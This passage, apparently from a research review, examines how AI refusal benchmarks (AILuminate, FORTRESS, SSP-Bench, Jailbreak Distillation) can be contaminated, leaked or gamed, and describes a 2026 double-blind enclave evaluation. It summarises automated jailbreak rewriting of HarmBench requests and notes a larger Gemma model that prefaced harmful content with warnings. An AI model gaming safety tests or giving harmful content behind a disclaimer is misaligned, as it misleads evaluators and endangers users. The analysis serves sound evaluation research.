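Related prompts can still weaken the comparison. Suppliers could write several variants of one prompt, as long as the variants were not essentially the same. A random draw can put one variant in the practice set and another in the official set, so training on the practice set would partly prepare a model for the hidden official set and shrink the gap. MLCommons required suppliers to submit the templates behind such variants, so it could keep each family of prompts in the same set, but Ghosh and colleagues describe the draw only as random.

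The scoring could create a gap between practice and hidden prompts even without exposure. AILuminate uses a group of language models to judge responses, and MLCommons fine-tuned some of them on labelled responses to practice prompts. These judges may therefore be more accurate on practice prompts than on hidden ones. Ghosh and colleagues designed the group to miss few harmful responses, even though this meant wrongly marking many safe ones as harmful. If the group makes that mistake less often on practice prompts, every model will look safer on them. To measure this effect, testers would need a control model that had trained on neither the practice prompts nor the hidden ones.

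A small gap is also limited evidence because both halves share the same suppliers' style. Comparing them can detect item memorization but mostly misses cue learning. AILuminate grades only responses to hazardous prompts, so a model that refused every request would earn the top grade.

### Missing practice scores

Neither the AILuminate paper nor MLCommons' technical guide gives practice and official scores side by side for any system. The guide calls the online practice test a very close approximation to the official one but gives no figures. Its rules let developers use practice results internally but not publish them under MLCommons' name, which discourages publication.

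The most useful comparison would be of scores before and after tuning on the practice prompts. MLCommons permits such tuning, and its guide recommends one version of the practice test for repeated use during alignment. But Ghosh and colleagues list training on sample prompts among the ways a benchmark can fail. They also warn that MLCommons may exclude developers who raise their scores without a matching gain in safety. That rule would be hard to enforce without knowing how much of a gain on the practice set carries over to the hidden set. Marker strings would make training on the practice prompts easier to detect, but MLCommons did not adopt them for version 1.0.

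MLCommons could measure the carry-over itself by tuning one copy of an open model on the practice prompts, leaving another copy unchanged and running both through the practice and official tests. It should use the online practice test, which has the same private judges as the official one. The offline version uses an openly available judge such as Llama Guard, so a difference between its scores and the official ones could come from the judge.

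Two sources disagree about where the 1,200 public prompts came from. Ghosh and colleagues say that MLCommons published 10% of the practice set and that the rest is available on request. The technical guide describes the public prompts as a random sample of the official test, which would mean that a tenth of the hidden set is public. The paper's account is more plausible, because publishing official prompts would defeat the purpose of hiding them.

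### How hidden prompts leak

The official AILuminate test requires a model to be available through a hosting service or an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model. Each test therefore sends the hidden prompts in readable form to the company that runs the model. That company could store them in its logs, and a team that later collects requests for training might include them without knowing where they came from.

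Developers may be especially likely to notice harmful prompts. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) note in *FORTRESS* that developers monitor requests for signs of misuse, both automatically and by hand. A company that turns suspicious requests into refusal examples could accidentally add a secret test to its safety-tuning data.

Such a leak doesn't affect the score of the model being tested, because that model is already trained. It affects the same developer's later models, so a hidden set becomes less trustworthy with each use. MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for leaks. If a new model did clearly better on prompts its developer had already received than on reserve prompts from the same suppliers, a leak would be a likely explanation.

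To keep test prompts hidden, testers usually rely on contracts and on promises not to log requests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that these measures cannot rule out an accidental leak.

Keeping prompts secret also does not prevent exposure through selection, in which a developer tests many versions and publishes the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that one company had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. A large hidden test set limits the benefit of selection. Suppose 27 versions each respond safely to 90% of all possible prompts, and their failures are independent. The best score would on average be about 5.5 points too high on a 100-prompt test, but only about half a point too high on a 12,000-prompt test. Version 1.0 of AILuminate did not strictly limit the number of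 tests per developer.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

Testers can avoid sending prompts to a developer if they have their own copy of the model. This is easy when the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) are public, but companies guard the weights of proprietary models. Trask and colleagues know of no company that has given a leading model's weights to an outside tester just to protect a benchmark.

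On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither the developer nor the evaluator had to reveal its secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small proprietary model, with unpublished AILuminate prompts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), these prompts came from the reserve set. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on the same model, using its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated both tests.

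The tests took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read the contents. The chip also uses a secret key to sign a fingerprint of the running software. Anyone can check whether this fingerprint matches the published software.

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the tester prepares the prompts and the scoring code.
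2. One of them starts the enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. This gives that party no special power except the ability to shut the enclave down.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check that it is running the software they agreed on.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the prompts, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Both upload their real files through encrypted connections. No code runs until both have approved it.
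6. Each side can read the other's code, except for parts that the other has blacked out. The software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
7. The model responds to the prompts inside the enclave. The tester receives summary results, and the enclave closes.

The sixth step deals with a problem that encryption alone doesn't solve. Both sides may have trade secrets in their code as well as their files, but neither wants to run hidden code that could copy its files. Even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, so a tester can let a company hide the order of those operations as long as none of them can transmit a prompt.

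A 2024 trial had shown only that the basic method worked. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had confidential material to protect. In the 2026 tests, both sides contributed confidential material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. Trask and colleagues put the added computing overhead at less than 5%.

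Neither Google DeepMind's announcement nor OpenMined's account gives a safety score for Gemini. The pilot mainly showed that an outside group can test a company's private model without revealing the test prompts to the company.

### What the pilot can't establish

The protection depends on trust in a few organisations. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to work together to break it. In this pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud service, so the testers had to rely more on the chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA. The testers could inspect most of the software, but not the lowest layers, which the chip makers keep closed. A security flaw in any layer could also expose the prompts. The arrangement would be more convincing with a cloud service unconnected to the model's developer.

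The enclave protects prompts only from the moment they enter it. It can't show that nobody leaked them earlier, for example through a supplier or a previous test. It also doesn't show what the model was trained on, so the pilot would not have detected it if Google had trained Gemini on AILuminate's practice prompts or on older public prompts with similar wording.

If the reserve prompts did stay secret, a high score on them would make item memorization an unlikely explanation, but it would not rule out cue learning. A score on secret prompts alone also doesn't show the old–new gap. AVERI could measure that gap by running the practice and reserve prompts in the same enclave, with the same judges. Singapore's prompts would be harder to use this way unless its institute also had a comparable public set.

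Testers also may not know exactly what was in the enclave, because the signed fingerprint identifies the software but the weights remain hidden from them. A company's public service may include filters that are separate from the model. Testers could send harmless questions to both the enclave and the public service and check whether the responses are similar.

### The case for public tests

Hiding prompts makes it harder for outsiders to find a benchmark's flaws. Golchin and Wetter could only show how repetitive AdvBench is because its prompts are public. Publishing prompts also lets other researchers repeat a test, check whether its labels are reasonable and see which requests a model failed. With a fully secret test, the public has to trust the organisation that runs it.

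An organisation that runs private tests may have a conflict of interest. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that some companies build private tests while also selling access or advice to the developers they assess. They also worry that many separate private tests would produce conflicting rankings that nobody could reconcile.

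They propose hiding a benchmark's content (the prompts, correct answers and scoring rules) while publishing its design (what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so). The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, an American university admissions test. It keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

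Truong and colleagues point out that a student remembers little of an exam and can't easily pass it on, whereas an AI company receives the full text of every question and can store it. AI tests therefore need stricter secrecy than exams for people.

Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models of how people respond to rewards. Developers who know exactly which prompts will determine their score can work on those alone, but otherwise they have to prepare more broadly. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion depends on how developers respond. Openness can be better when it leads to real improvement instead of gaming. In refusal testing, a published list of harm categories could help a developer train a model to recognise those harms in general, while a published list of prompts makes it easier to memorise the prompts.

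AILuminate comes close to this proposal. MLCommons publishes its hazard definitions and grading thresholds but keeps the official prompts and the judges secret. It hides the judges because a developer could otherwise use them to block any model response they would mark as harmful. Outsiders therefore can't check the judges, even though Ghosh and colleagues identify the judges' mistakes as the largest source of error they have observed.

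Its random split keeps some of the benefits of openness. Anyone who obtains the practice prompts can look for repetition, unclear wording or mistaken categories, and can expect the same faults about as often in the hidden half. Few private benchmarks allow this. Outsiders still have to trust MLCommons to keep the halves separate, and the paper's authors include employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, which make models that the benchmark could test. That doesn't mean those companies have seen the hidden prompts, but a public account of who has access would help.

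### FORTRESS's unpublished scores

*FORTRESS*, a benchmark from Scale AI, also has a public set and a private one. It covers threats to national security and public safety, such as weapons, terrorism and organised crime. Experts wrote 500 public prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and paired each with a harmless request on a similar topic. For every harmful prompt, they also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous response would contain. A panel of three language models answers these questions for each response, and the tested model's risk score is the average percentage answered yes.

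On the public set, risk scores ranged from 14.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78.1 for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused 21.8% of the harmless requests, the highest rate of the 26 models. Knight and colleagues promised to release results for the private set later, so their paper doesn't compare scores on the two sets.

Those results would be useful even for the original 26 models. They all came out before *FORTRESS* was public, so any gap between their public and private scores would mostly reflect differences between the prompts. Testers could use these models as controls in a difference-in-differences comparison, subtracting their gap from that of a newer model that may have trained on the public set.

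The private prompts may still have had some exposure. The experts developed prompts by testing tactics on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. If they wrote the private set the same way, earlier drafts could be in those companies' logs. Scale AI also shared its datasets with the developers before publication, and its statement about the sharing does not distinguish between the public and private sets.

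### Writing new prompts for every test

Generated tests don't depend on long-term secrecy. Their creators publish a method for writing prompts and replace the prompts when they become too familiar. *SSP-Bench*, whose comparison of old and new safety scores was discussed earlier, works this way.

Deniz and colleagues start each round by having a language model choose topics within a field such as safety. Software then retrieves source material on each topic, and the language model uses this material to write test prompts. Automatic checks remove prompts that are off topic, unclear or no longer harmful. Three small models respond to the rest. The next round's prompts are meant to be harder if these models do too well and easier if they do too badly.

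The only source given for safety prompts in the paper's main text is the database of real incidents, but according to an appendix, the program retrieves relevant prompts from existing red-teaming collections. If the program uses both, some of the new prompts are based on old public ones, which models may already have seen.

A generated benchmark is useful for comparing models over time only if a fresh version gives similar results. Deniz and colleagues ran the whole process three times, and the safety rankings from different runs had an average Kendall's tau of about 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. Testers could therefore create a new version for each generation of models without greatly changing the ranking. The absolute scores are less reliable because they depend on how hard the selected prompts are.

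The smallest and largest versions of Google's Gemma 3 scored about the same on the old tests (93.3% and 92.2%) but differed on the new prompts (93.8% and 85.5%). In responses to a separate set of harmful prompts, the team found that the larger model often began with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full. Prior exposure doesn't explain the gap between the two models well unless it affected the larger one more, which is possible because larger models tend to memorize more. Another possible explanation is that the smaller model was less able to follow complicated requests.

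*SSP-Bench* also includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On these, however, all 14 models in the main comparison did better with the new prompts, answering a larger share of them than of the old ones. Grok 4, for example, answered 88.3% of the old prompts and 99.6% of the new ones. If developers had trained their models to answer the old harmless prompts, we would expect the opposite. But the new prompts may have looked less alarming, so this is weak evidence against exposure.

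### Renewing a benchmark by transforming old requests

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) creates new tests from old harmful requests. The researchers start with 200 requests from HarmBench and use existing automated methods to rewrite each one in ways meant to get past a model's safeguards. They try the rewritten prompts on four small open models, keep a selection and use it to test every other model. They can renew the benchmark by adding newer models or rewriting methods, or by repeating the process with different random choices.

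The resulting prompts were much harder than the originals. Across ten test models, the average attack success rate was 18.4% for HarmBench's own prompts and 81.8% for the most effective single-turn selection. This difference provides almost no evidence about whether the models had trained on HarmBench, because only the new prompts were designed to defeat safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues also show that selection alone can strongly affect a score. Prompts picked at random from the rewritten pool had an average attack success rate of 53.1%, while those that had worked on the most development models reached 81.8%. Both sets came from the same pool and were equally new, so the extra 29 points came entirely from choosing harder prompts. *SSP-Bench*'s selection for difficulty could have a similar effect.

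### When new prompts stay too close to old ones

A newly worded prompt can contain the same request as an old one. Every test that *Jailbreak Distillation* produces from HarmBench contains the same underlying requests, no matter how often researchers regenerate it. Knight and colleagues describe HarmBench as drawing on AdvBench, so some of those requests may date back to 2023. A model trained on the original prompts has already learned something about each request.

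This matters because training carries over most strongly to similar text. In Dekoninck and colleagues' mathematics experiments, score inflation was on average 2.3 times as large when measured with new problems as when measured with paraphrases. If the same ratio held for refusals, a model whose refusal rate was 10 points higher on old prompts than on new ones would show a gap of only about 4 points when tested with paraphrases. Using paraphrases as the new prompts would therefore overstate its refusal rate on new prompts by about 6 points.

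Refusal training shows a similar pattern. Xue and colleagues' model wrongly refused harmless prompts more often when those prompts closely resembled its training prompts. The same tendency would make a model look safer on harmful prompts derived from its training data than on unrelated ones.

Similarity filters remove only part of the problem. *SSP-Bench* discards a candidate if its cosine similarity to another is above 0.95, which means the two are almost identical in meaning. A threshold this high can let many similar prompts through. In Golchin and Wetter's analysis of AdvBench, nearly twice as many prompts counted as duplicated at 0.85 as at 0.95, though the two studies' scales may not match exactly because different embedding models give different values. *SSP-Bench* also gives novelty less weight than how well a prompt separates models, so a prompt that resembles an old one can still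 be selected if models respond to it differently.

Deniz and colleagues provide an indirect check. They divided their safety prompts into 830 based directly on source material and 938 mutations, in which the program had changed the wording but kept the harmful intent. The model rankings on both groups agreed about equally well with the ranking on older refusal tests, with a Kendall's tau of 0.732 for the source-based prompts and 0.735 for the mutations. If the mutations had been much closer to the old tests, we might have expected a stronger match. But exposure that raised every model's score by a similar amount wouldn't show up in the rankings, so the average safety rate for each group would be more informative.

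Overlap can also come from the language model that writes the prompts. It may have been trained on AdvBench and similar sets, and could reproduce their phrasing when asked for a new harmful request. Ghosh and colleagues list a different risk, that a tested model may have an advantage if it helped write the test. They had suppliers record whether a language model had produced any part of a prompt, which lets testers compare results on prompts that people wrote with results on the rest.

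Making new prompts less similar to the old ones brings back the problem of matching, since the new prompts may also be harder. One solution is to write prompts that differ from the old ones to varying degrees: close paraphrases, different requests in the same category and style, and requests that also differ in style. A control model should respond to all of them. If an exposed model's advantage over the control shrinks steadily as the prompts become less familiar, exposure is a more likely explanation than difficulty alone.
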